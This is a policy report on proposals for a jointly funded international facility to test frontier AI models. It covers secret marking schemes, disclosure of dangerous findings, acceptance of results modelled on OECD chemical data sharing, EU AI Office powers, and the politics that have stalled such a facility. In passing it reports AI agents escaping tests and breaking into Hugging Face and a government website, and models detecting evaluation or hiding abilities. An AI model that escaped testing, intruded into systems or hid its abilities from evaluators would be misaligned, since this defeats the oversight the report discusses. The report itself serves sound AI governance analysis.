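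A testing facility could build something similar with a sealed computer. One government would load its secret marking scheme, the facility would enter a model's answers, and the computer would return a single verdict. The facility would have to limit how often anyone could use the computer. If it marked four-option multiple-choice questions one at a time, a tester could work out any answer in at most three tries. A single pass or fail for a hundred answers would reveal much less.

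The system would work less well for AI than for plutonium, because instruments can measure the plutonium in a container, but someone has to judge whether a page of advice would help a beginner. In the International Network's joint exercises, AI judges often disagreed with human reviewers even on easier questions. The other members also couldn't tell whether the government that supplied the marking scheme had made it too lenient. A sealed computer is therefore best for factual questions with short answers.

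### What Britain and the United States publish now

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump signed in June 2026, directs officials to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities (Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not list allied governments among the recipients.

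In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. She wants research centres that already do classified government work to assess the models first, with officials still making the final decision. These centres take no money from developers but depend on government departments for funding.

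Britain publishes much more. According to CEPA, within a week of Anthropic's decision that Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release, the British institute publicly warned that the model could break into previously secure critical infrastructure. In its December report on OpenAI's models, the institute gave the success rates and described mistakes in its own set-up.

The institute appears to be more careful about biology. CEPA reports that before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that the released model had none of them. The public could learn how many there were and that they had been fixed, which is reassuring and gives attackers little help.

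If both countries joined a jointly funded facility, they would have to agree on how much to publish about cyber tests. American officials might object to publishing a score if it could help others guess what classified American tests measure.

### One finding, four ways to handle it

In this invented example, a facility has ten members, four of which already share intelligence. Testers confirm that a model due for release in 60 days gives beginners substantial help with a biological weapon when someone bypasses its safeguards. The facility needs ten days to write its report, the developer needs 20 to repair the safeguards, and a new test takes five.

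The table compares four ways to handle the finding, with time counted from the day testers confirm it. The annex contains the score and a general description of the test, but omits the marking scheme and the model's advice.

| | Developer | The four allies | The other six members | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public verdict, restricted annex | Prompts, day 10 | Annex, day 10 | Annex, day 10 | Verdict, day 10 |
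| Cleared staff from the four allies | Prompts, day 10 | Full evidence, day 0 | Verdict, day 10 | Verdict, day 10 |
| Weapons tests left to national institutes | Prompts, when the testing state chooses | Full evidence for the testing state on day 0; its allies see what it shares | What the testing state shares | What the testing state publishes |
| Developer first, 30-day deadline | Prompts, day 1 | Verdict, day 26 | Verdict, day 26 | Verdict, day 26 |

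The OPCW's investigation of a poisoning in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018 is a good precedent for a public verdict with a restricted annex. Britain asked the OPCW to identify the chemical. Inspectors took their own samples from the victims and the sites, and collected portions of the British samples for comparison. OPCW-designated laboratories then analysed them. The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018), published less than six weeks after the poisoning, confirmed Britain's identification without naming the chemical. Its name and structure were only in a classified report for member states. At Britain's request, that report went to all of them, including Russia, according to the UK government's *Salisbury incident*.

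The Salisbury case was unusually easy in one respect, because the state that requested the investigation wanted everyone to see the result. A state whose own company had made a dangerous model might not want the findings released. The inspectors' summary also did not discuss who had used the chemical, which was the most contentious question.

The more people read an annex, the more likely it is to leak. Suppose each reader has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a year. If ten governments allow 20 readers each, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18 per cent. If four governments allow five readers each, it is about 2 per cent. This is a strong reason for the wider annex to omit anything that would help an attacker.

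Using cleared staff from only four members limits how many people see the full evidence and lets testers draw on secret knowledge. The political disadvantage is that six governments would be helping to pay for tests whose evidence they could not examine, while the country that made the model might be one of the four with access.

If national institutes run these tests, no secrets have to cross a border. The facility could still test for deception, bias and weak safeguards against ordinary crime. But the testing state might withhold findings to protect a domestic company, or because its intelligence agencies wanted to use the model for hacking. For nuclear weapons, there may be no alternative to national testing, given the treaty.

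Warning the developer first gives it time to repair the model before criminals hear about the weakness. The British institute's work on GPT-5 suggests that this can work when the developer cooperates. Without the deadline, a developer that cannot repair the model might keep asking for extensions. In the example, the repair passes on day 26, but the verdict would come out on day 30 even if the repair had failed.

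A repair period achieves little for a model that people can already download. The facility should warn all members at once so that they can take precautions, such as asking suppliers of laboratory materials to check orders more carefully. Bradley told CEPA that he could imagine sharing such a warning even with China if a model could help build a biological weapon. The warning could leave out the prompts and the model's advice.

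A cyber test may also uncover an unknown flaw in common software, in which case the facility would need to tell the software's maker as well as the model's developer. The American executive order sets up a clearinghouse to confirm such flaws and coordinate repairs. A facility could report flaws to that clearinghouse, but it would need a similar arrangement for software made outside the United States.

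The facility should combine these approaches. A small team with security clearances would run the biological, chemical and most sensitive cyber tests and give the developer the prompts immediately. If the model was not yet available, the other members would get the annex and the public would get the verdict once the fix worked, or after 30 days at the latest. States with nuclear weapons would remain responsible for testing models for nuclear risks.

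### Relying on evidence a state may not see

Under nuclear safeguards, governments already rely to some extent on inspectors' conclusions about their neighbours without seeing the detailed evidence. Doing the same for an AI model is harder because the testing methods are much newer and experts still disagree about them.

How much evidence a state needs to see also depends on the verdict. A country planning to buy a foreign model loses some time and convenience if the facility wrongly calls the model dangerous, but its people may be harmed if the facility wrongly finds no danger. The developer's home state has more to lose from a false alarm, so it will want better evidence for a finding of danger than the buying countries will.

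A restricted annex would let all ten members check how the testers chose their tasks, how often they repeated them and how large the margin of error was. The members would still have to accept the marking scheme without checking it. Each of the six members without cleared staff could choose an independent scientist, acceptable to the four allies, who would read everything and tell that member only whether the evidence supported the verdict.

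Members with doubts about an American model might prefer a scientist from outside Britain to read the evidence for them, because Britain depends on American goodwill for access to most of the models. Britain might otherwise seem a natural choice, since its prime minister wanted the country to act as "honest brokers" between nations on AI, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

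Members could also test the facility's team by sending it ten models, some trained to hide an ability in a harmless subject, without saying which. A team that guessed would classify all ten correctly about once in 1,024 attempts. Passing would show that the team could find hidden abilities, but not that it would report them honestly if a member government wanted them kept secret.

Warning the developer first creates a different problem for members, because the developer may block the exact prompts it received without fixing the underlying weakness. The facility should therefore use new prompts for the second test and keep them from the developer until that test is finished.

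Results from national institutes are the hardest to accept. If the United States tests an American model against a secret threshold and announces that the model is safe, Kenya has only the US government's word, and the American economy benefits from sales of the model. The facility could share the announcement with its members, but it should not present the conclusion as its own.

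## What would it mean for member states to accept the results?

A state that accepted the facility's results could be promising to treat the test data as valid, to adopt the finding that a model is dangerous, or to block the model because of that finding. Accepting the data alone would bring most of the savings, and governments have done this with chemical tests for years. The EU has gone furthest with AI. One EU office can test a model and take it off the market in 27 countries, but only because those countries already share a system of law. Other states could realistically promise to accept the data, and perhaps the findings, while deciding for themselves which models to allow.

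### One model, three responses

Suppose the facility tests a new model on ten practice networks and it breaks into seven. The member states have agreed that a model is dangerous if it breaks into six or more, so the facility reports that this one has crossed the threshold. Three members each respond differently to the report.

| | Accepts the score of seven? | Accepts that the model is dangerous? | What it does |
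|---|---|---|---|
| Country K | Yes | Yes | Allows the model |
| Country L | Yes | Yes | Blocks the model |
| Country M | Yes | No | Allows the model |

K lets companies buy the model because they want to find security flaws in their own networks before criminals do. M's experts think the practice networks were too easy, and would call a model dangerous only if it broke into eight of them. But all three countries have accepted the data, since none of them disputes the score or makes the developer repeat the test.

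Members could get most of the savings without promising to accept the facility's findings. In the earlier worked example, pooling cut the work of testing one model for ten countries from 1,000 staff-weeks to 300. Members spent 100 of those 300 on reading the results and making local checks. Promising to accept the findings could save at most those 100 staff-weeks, and probably fewer, because someone would still have to check the safeguards in each language.

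A promise by member states to block dangerous models would not reduce the amount of testing, but it would prevent a developer from launching such a model in whichever member country had the loosest rules.

### How countries share chemical tests

The clearest working example of accepting data is the Mutual Acceptance of Data system for chemicals, run by the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries. A company that wants to sell a pesticide in several countries may have to give each regulator safety evidence, and without an agreement it might have to repeat the same tests for each one. According to the OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019), its shared rules aim to end duplicate work and avoid barriers to trade.

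The OECD requires participating countries to accept a test done in another participating country if the laboratory followed both the OECD's Test Guidelines and its principles of Good Laboratory Practice. The guidelines describe how to do each kind of test, and the principles cover how a laboratory plans, carries out and records its work. Countries must accept the data "for assessment purposes", but they don't have to reach the same decision, so one can still ban a pesticide that another allows.

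All 38 OECD members and seven other countries take part in the data system, which also reduces animal testing, according to the OECD's *Chemical safety and biosafety*. A 2019 OECD report estimated that the organisation's work on chemicals saved more than €309 million a year and called the data system a major basis for the savings. *Chemical safety and biosafety*, a later web page, credits the system with the whole amount. An earlier OECD estimate, based on data from 2006 to 2008, was about €177 million a year after deducting the programme's costs. The OECD was estimating the value of its own work, so the figures are better evidence that the savings are large than of their exact size.

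*OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals*, from APEC, the forum of Pacific-rim economies, says peer pressure within the OECD helps make members keep such agreements. Peer pressure may not be enough for AI, because a government has much more to lose from a bad report on its leading AI company than from one on a single pesticide.

The OECD does all this without a shared laboratory. Countries can rely on each other's laboratories because they have agreed how to do the tests. For AI, the International Network's guidance on making evaluations comparable is an early, limited equivalent of the Test Guidelines. The EU is working with experts on requirements for the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators, which the European Commission considers critical to the credibility of their work. Those requirements could develop into something like Good Laboratory Practice for AI.

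Even with good standards, AI test results would be harder to accept than chemical test results. A chemical is the same substance in every laboratory, but a developer can change a model overnight. A model may also detect that it is being tested, and national institutes have got different scores even from the same model.

Scale AI, an American company, has already announced a partnership with the American institute to develop voluntary tests. A developer could take the tests once and choose whether to share the results with institutes in other countries. The announcement included no promise by those institutes to accept the results.

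### One evaluator for 27 countries

The EU's AI Office is the closest thing to a single evaluator acting for many states. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act.

Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model and require a developer to reduce the model's risks. It can also ask the developer to restrict sales of the model or withdraw it. Developers that break the rules face fines of up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. The European Commission says the office will still begin with technical discussions and may use these powers if those are not enough.

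Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office test a model to check whether a developer is complying when the developer's answers are insufficient, or to investigate EU-wide risks. The office must first consult a board of member states' representatives. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows testers to be given access to the model's weights and everything that the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers did, which provides a legal way to protect secret test questions that pass through the developer's machines. Before choosing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months.

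So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. One set of questions covered security, outside testing and monitoring models after release. Another set, on copyright and training data, went to companies that had not published summaries of that data.

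On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said investigations could follow.

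There is no public sign that the office has tested a model under its new powers. In late November it was still asking experts for proposals on how evaluators could work inside developers' companies, ahead of a workshop in January 2027 (European Commission's *Call for participants*). The office may also be short of staff. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

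It is also unclear how far the law applies before a model goes on sale. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules would not apply during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Under either interpretation, the office cannot count on getting a model early enough to warn anyone before release.

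The office can act for 27 countries because an EU regulation applies directly in all of them. SpringLex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) reproduces the rule that gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to enforce these developers' duties, though national authorities can ask it to act. If the Commission takes a model off the market, the members do not vote on whether to accept the decision, because they have in effect agreed in advance to accept the data, the finding and the consequences. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts instead of in 27 national systems.

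Without such central control, member states can be slow to set up supervision, as with the parts of the AI Act that national authorities enforce. In November, ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework* reported that the Commission had criticised Estonia for such delays. The Estonian minister responsible said she would prefer a central EU authority.

If the facility's members included Britain, Japan and the United States, they would have no common parliament or court. A treaty could still bind their governments, but most would probably need new domestic laws before they could block a model based on the facility's findings.

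### What the founding agreement should say about results

The agreement would need to set common thresholds and specify how long results remain valid. It would also need to include a right to retest, a way for developers to appeal and an exception for national security.

Members need common thresholds only if they want to accept findings as well as data. The thresholds would have to specify the test, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. Having four or five levels of danger, instead of one line between safe and dangerous, would also help. Member L could then restrict models at level three and above, and member M those at level four and above, and both would be using the facility's finding.

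A result should lapse when the developer changes the model's weights, gives it new tools or loosens its safeguards. A reassuring result should also lapse after a fixed time, perhaps six months, because testers may find ways to get better performance from the same model. A model that broke into only three networks in January might break into six in July with better instructions. A finding of danger should stand until the facility has tested a repaired version. The EU's rules already let the Commission reopen a closed case if the risks from a model change significantly or if the original decision relied on misleading information.

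Members and developers should be able to ask for a retest, but this right needs limits because scores vary by chance. Suppose a model is classed as dangerous if it breaks into at least six of ten networks, and it has an independent 65 per cent chance of breaking into each one. It would avoid that classification about 25 per cent of the time. If the developer could ask for two more tests and keep the most favourable of the three results, the figure would rise to about 58 per cent. If the facility instead counted all 30 attempts together, with a threshold of 18, the figure would be about 22 per cent. The facility should therefore add new results to the old ones, as long as the model has not changed.

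Developers also need a way to appeal, since a mistaken finding could cost them a lot of money. The EU gives them at least 21 days to reply to preliminary findings that could lead to a fine. They can see the documents cited in the findings with secrets removed. Named outside lawyers and experts can usually see the full versions but may not pass them on. A testing facility could let a developer's outside experts examine secret test questions on the same terms.

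Giving the developer 21 days to reply would be too long for some findings about weapons. If the facility took ten days to write its report and had to publish a verdict by day 30, the reply period would end a day after that deadline. The facility should publish on time anyway and note that the developer disagrees. The Commission can similarly block a model in an emergency before it opens a case, if it has initial evidence that the developer broke the law. A panel of scientists from countries without a large developer could hear the appeal later and order a retest or a correction.

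The exception for national security would be the hardest clause to write, because governments will insist on one and could use it to escape every other promise. A narrow version would let a member block a model that the facility had found harmless, or rely on its own tests before its armed forces used a model. It would not let the member demand that the developer repeat the facility's test, nor would it let the member stop the facility from reporting a result to other members. A member that used the exception should have to tell the other members in writing and renew its claim every year, so that they would know how often it made such claims, even though they might never learn its reasons.

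### What joint ownership adds

Countries accept chemical tests from laboratories they do not own. They may not need to own an AI laboratory together once the methods for testing AI models are as settled as those for chemicals. A country could then rely on the British or American institute under an agreement like the OECD's, which would cost much less than a new facility.

Until then, a part-owner would have rights that a foreign customer lacks. A part-owner could vote on the thresholds, send its own staff to watch a test, and order a retest if it doubted the result. It could also see how the testers had reached a finding, even if some of the evidence were in a restricted annex. CEPA notes that governments do not want to depend on companies' claims or on classified assessments by the US government. Even the British institute answers to British ministers, who could change its priorities without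 consulting other countries.

Herbie Bradley doubts that any single outside evaluator could set standards for the whole world. The same doubt applies to a jointly owned facility, though countries would have more reason to follow its standards if they had voted on them.

Governments that jointly own the facility can still disagree on how much risk to allow. Suppose K and L both estimate that allowing the model would create a 1 in 100 chance each year of an attack costing each of them £50 billion, which is an expected cost of £500 million a year each. If K's economy would gain £800 million a year from the model and L's would gain £300 million, K has reason to allow it and L has reason to block it. But K would block it too if its government were cautious enough to count disasters at twice their cost, since the expected cost would then be £1 billion a year. Further tests could improve the estimate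 of 1 in 100, but each government would still have to decide how cautious to be.

Real governments differ in the same way. In October, Virkkunen said a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. In June, by contrast, the US government had let some American organisations return to Claude Mythos 5 before anyone else.

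L's ban would also give it only limited protection, because criminals could use the model in K to attack networks in L. As a member of the facility, L would at least get a warning and some time to improve its defences, but only K could stop the model's sale within its own borders.

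## Why has no state taken the idea forward?

By December 2026, no government seemed to have publicly offered money, a site or a draft treaty for a pooled testing facility. The closest any came was in September, when leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission called for "trusted evaluation" in every region and for talks about a new international institution. They described an institution that would set rules and check compliance, but did not mention a laboratory. No state has gone further, probably because every government able to start a facility already has an alternative it prefers. The United States can insist on seeing American models first, Britain has the best-funded national institute, and the EU has a law and its own evaluator. Countries with none of these would gain the most from pooling, but they haven't drafted a plan for others to join.

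### What the 20 countries asked for

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) at the United Nations in New York on 21 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Its 22 signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that did not sign. Only five of the International Network's ten members signed: Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore.

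The leaders wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and independent evaluation by people with "sufficient access to assess risks". They did not say who should employ these evaluators, so a developer could comply by hiring a private firm.

They also asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in all regions access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". The last request is close to the main argument for a pooled facility, which would give a country like Kenya results it could trust and a vote on what to test. But access to trusted evaluation could also mean something weaker, such as Britain sending Kenya a report.

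The leaders of Norway and Finland asked UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Someone would have to test models to find out whether they had crossed a threshold, but the leaders did not say who.

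Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out that the appeal does not create a UN agency, technical thresholds or a global testing regime, all of which governments would have to negotiate. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to explore the proposed institution, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argued that the EU and the United States could act immediately by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. The likely delay is a strong argument against a UN institution, but a weaker one against a laboratory that ten countries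 could found by themselves. Such a laboratory couldn't fine companies, however.

### What the signatories did next

Within two months, several signatories had taken practical steps on AI, but none of these led towards a joint laboratory.

Australia chose a national law. On 10 November its government announced that it would require frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluation of their models, report incidents quickly and maintain security controls. A new regulator would enforce the rules with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). On the same day, the government published the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent had got into one of its health websites. It had not yet published draft legislation or decided which models the law would cover. The duty to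 allow independent evaluation could eventually help a pooled facility if Australia approved the facility as an evaluator.

Seven weeks after helping to launch the appeal, Norway chose a bilateral agreement of the kind that national institutes have been making since 2024. British and Norwegian ministers signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) two days after the Australian announcement. The UK AI Security Institute and its counterpart AI Norway will share good practice on testing and what they know about the abilities and risks of advanced models. The statement provides for no joint centre or budget and creates no legal obligations.

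Canada seemed more interested in working with others. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, called in October for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern secure, democratic technology, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). But such a coalition may spend most of its money on data centres and models, which cost far more than testing.

In November, Canada joined Bahrain, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway in signing the "Paris call for AI safety and security". Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign,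 and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

The Paris call is more useful for a pooled facility than the September appeal, because it includes two leading developers and a promise about testing. The six governments could ask to do some of that testing together. They would still rely on voluntary access, which the US government has shown it can interrupt.

The European Commission's position is less clear. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, signed the September appeal. In October its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Act was sufficient to deal with the risks from rogue AI systems, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The Commission could consistently be satisfied with its own law and want rules for everyone else, but it would then have little reason to pay for a second evaluator. Its shortage of staff may be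 the best argument for changing its mind, because a shared laboratory could run tests that the AI Office has the legal power to order but has not yet, as far as the public knows, begun.

### Britain as a broker

Britain would be an obvious country to start a facility, since it has experienced testers and a history of wanting to lead. But it didn't sign the September appeal, and ministers do not seem to have explained why. That month, Andy Burnham told the UN he wanted Britain to be an "honest broker" who would help draw up "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. He promised to make this the main focus of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

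Britain may have stayed out because, as a broker, it preferred not to sign a text that the United States and China have both avoided. It was also about to need American goodwill to regain access to new models, which could explain its absence too. Both explanations are guesses.

One advantage of the G20 is that the United States, China and the EU all belong to it. But a reluctant member has many chances to weaken a text, and LBC expected friction because President Trump had said he would resist attempts to rein in what he calls "super intelligence".

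If Burnham got common standards, countries could more easily accept each other's test results, much as OECD countries do with chemicals. That might reduce the need for a joint laboratory, so his plan could fully succeed without bringing one any closer.

Britain also benefits from the present arrangement. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in October that the country was well placed to help lead work on AI safety guidelines, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Much of that standing comes from Britain having its own institute, and founding a joint one would mean sharing that institute or at least creating a competitor to it. Supporters of pooling can make their case again at the AI summit planned for Geneva in June 2027.

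### The United States and China

In March 2026, before the summer's incidents, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026) argued that binding international agreements on AI were close to impossible. The United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them itself, so it has no incentive to constrain them through an international agreement. China, it argued, cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

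The US position has changed since March, when the government preferred to shield its companies from almost any regulation. By late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the administration had spent two months restricting frontier models and releasing them selectively, "with few rules or transparency". The government was willing to hold back American companies, but it wanted to decide when and how by itself. A facility with a fixed testing programme and voting members would take away some of that freedom.

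In October the administration dropped its request that companies withhold new models from British testers, which The Straits Times read as a softer stance on international AI safety efforts. But letting one close ally test models again is a much smaller step than helping to pay for a laboratory where other countries could outvote the United States.

A change of party in Washington might not make much difference. On 7 October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a plan for frontier AI. She wants NIST to develop standards, with continuous testing by government and independent experts. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, she would also work with allies on common standards and set up a secure emergency line to China. Her plan is much stricter than the administration's voluntary approach, but it centres on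 a national standards agency.

Wilkinson and colleagues' view of China is harder to check because they describe its interests rather than report an official refusal. Their view fits China's absence from both the September appeal and the Paris call. Some leading Chinese developers also have a different idea of safety. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, argues that security comes from wide access to models, according to TechCentral. His company publishes the weights of its latest model, and a facility could test such a model without China's help or membership.

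Senior officials from the two governments met on 20 September and promised further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. These talks may reduce the danger from AI without strengthening the case for a jointly funded facility, because rivals can warn each other about an accident without sharing a laboratory.

Smaller countries worry mainly about being left without the technology. Wilkinson and colleagues found that middle powers had become less willing to support strict rules because they were worried about access to frontier models, and that many developing countries prioritized getting computing power and data. The American shutdown of two Anthropic models in June probably increased that worry. A government that depends on American models might hesitate to help pay for a body that could publish damaging findings about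 them.

### Competing designs

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of shared tester. It would be modeled on FINRA, a private, industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. AI companies would fund the new body, the US government would back it, and independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats.

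According to TechCentral, developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. The body would look for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, deception and risks from agents. Once its methods had proved reliable, every model, including foreign and open-weight ones, would have to pass its tests before being sold in the United States. Start-ups and universities would be exempt.

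Within a day, the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan. Developers would face a single thorough test instead of many, which is one of the main attractions of a pooled facility, without having ten governments on the council. Washington would keep its influence. Other countries might get useful results but would have no say in how the body worked. TechCentral, a South African publication, complained that no African government would have a voice in deciding which models reached its market.

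The plan also shares the weakness of any tester that depends on developers for money. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, pointed out that international standards bodies in banking and finance worked because countries and companies faced real consequences for ignoring them. He warned that a process limited to companies would solve the companies' problems while letting governments appear to act. Hassabis did not explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to take part.

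In September three of the biggest developers began to organise something similar themselves. OpenAI confirmed it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Two weeks later, Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, cited a report by the news site The Information giving the body's planned name. There seems to be no public confirmation that it has opened.

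Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in June for a federal agency, like the American aviation regulator, with the legal power to block unsafe models. This agency would also be national. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, was unenthusiastic even about a national agency, saying there would "not be an FDA for AI", a reference to the American medicines regulator.

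Scientists have also backed other designs. On 13 October around 400 of them, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems that are good at hacking and to keep a register of serious incidents. CNA reported that they wanted such models cut off from outside networks at first and placed under independent oversight. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He thinks recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not a threat to humanity's existence.

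| Design | Who would run it | Would it test models? |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | A mostly independent board, with US government backing | Yes |
| Amodei's federal agency | The US government | Probably, since it could block unsafe ones |
| Scientists' oversight body | An international organisation | Not its main task |
| Inspectorate suggested in September | UN members | Undecided |

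Of these, Hassabis's body is the most direct competitor, because it would do much the same work with the same scarce experts. The others could use a pooled facility's results, but their supporters are asking governments for the same political attention.

### Does a laboratory distract from enforcement?

Some campaigners for an AI treaty think a "CERN for AI" would do harm. They believe the world lacks enforcement and political will more than research. They think governments would most likely fund a laboratory that builds its own models and stays two or three generations behind the leading companies. In their view, this would give companies no new reason to be careful, while letting politicians claim to have acted.

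They would start instead with a treaty on red lines, meaning things that no developer may do or no model may be able to do, and create an inspectorate later. They point out that the EU passed its AI Act before settling every technical threshold, and later set up the office to enforce it. Similarly, countries first signed a general treaty to protect the ozone layer and later agreed on detailed limits in the Montreal Protocol.

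Much of this criticism doesn't apply to a facility that only tests. It would not compete with anyone's models, and at roughly £100 million a year it would not use up the money for everything else. The worry that it would divert political attention is more serious. A government that has just opened an international laboratory can put off passing a law, and most ministers will not fight for two new AI institutions at once.

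The usual reply is that nobody can enforce a rule without a way to measure compliance. Suppose a treaty bans any model that gives beginners substantial help with biological weapons. If the developer's tests find no such help and a rival government's tests find a lot, the inspectorate can't enforce the ban until someone both sides trust has tested the model.

But the inspectorate could get the trusted tests it needs without a joint laboratory. When the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons investigated the Salisbury poisoning, it sent its samples to laboratories it had already approved. An AI inspectorate could approve several national institutes and send each difficult case to two whose countries have no stake in the result.

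So far, Britain has only the skilled testers and the EU has only the legal powers. Neither case shows which should come first, and a group of countries could reasonably start with whichever is easier to agree on. For countries without a large AI developer, that is probably testing, since a treaty on red lines would do little without the United States and China.

### Which explanations hold up

No government has published its reasons for not proposing a facility, so every explanation is partly inference.

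| Explanation | What governments have said or done | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| One state controls access | US order in June 2026; White House request in September | That this has put others off proposing a facility |
| Secrecy | British ministers said testers need secret knowledge | That this also ruled out sharing less sensitive tests |
| Treaties are slow, models are fast | Britain ruled out founding an international body at the 2023 summit | That lack of time was the reason |
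| National control | Leaders in 2023 kept responsibility for their own rules; the EU has its own regulator and Australia plans to set one up | That governments want to choose the tests and see the results first |
| Cost | Nobody seems to have given this as a reason | All of it |
| No detailed proposal | None of the five main proposals includes acceptance of results | That a better plan would find a sponsor |

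The wish to keep **national control** is the explanation that fits the most countries. It explains why the United States wants to go first, why Australia is planning its own regulator after signing an international appeal, and why so many governments built institutes when they could have joined Britain's. It fits small states less well, because a country with no institute has little control to lose. Estonia's minister said she would prefer a central EU authority for AI supervision.

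**American control of access** is the best-documented explanation, but it doesn't fit the timing of the early decisions. Governments chose national institutes in 2023 and 2024, when companies were offering access to their models and the US government was not blocking it. American control may well explain why no government has suggested a facility since June 2026.

**Secrecy** accounts at most for the tests that need classified knowledge. It doesn't explain why governments have not pooled the rest.

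The time it takes to negotiate a treaty was a real obstacle before the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, which was only weeks away, but it is a less convincing explanation for the three years since. CERN's founders signed its convention in 1953, and the organisation came into being the following year. ITER took longer, and its members signed their agreement three years after the United States rejoined the project in 2003. If governments had started negotiating at the summit, they might have had a treaty by now. Models would have changed completely in the meantime, but the facility's job would have been to test the new ones.

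Cost is the weakest explanation. The estimated £100 million a year would come to £5 million each if the 20 countries that signed the September appeal split it equally. The poorest of them could not afford that, but Germany or Canada easily could. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a forecast of $98 billion for Chinese AI investment in 2025 and a figure of $110 billion for private AI investment in the United States, so cost hardly explains why those two countries have stayed out.

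**The lack of a detailed proposal** probably matters more than it seems. A minister who liked the idea of a pooled facility would have no draft treaty to take to the cabinet and would have to commission one first. Hassabis, by contrast, proposed a body with a board, a 30-day testing period and a route to legal force, and he wanted it running by the end of the year. That was specific enough for company chiefs to respond to. He had other advantages too, since he had spent months briefing officials and rivals, and the body he proposed suited his fellow executives.

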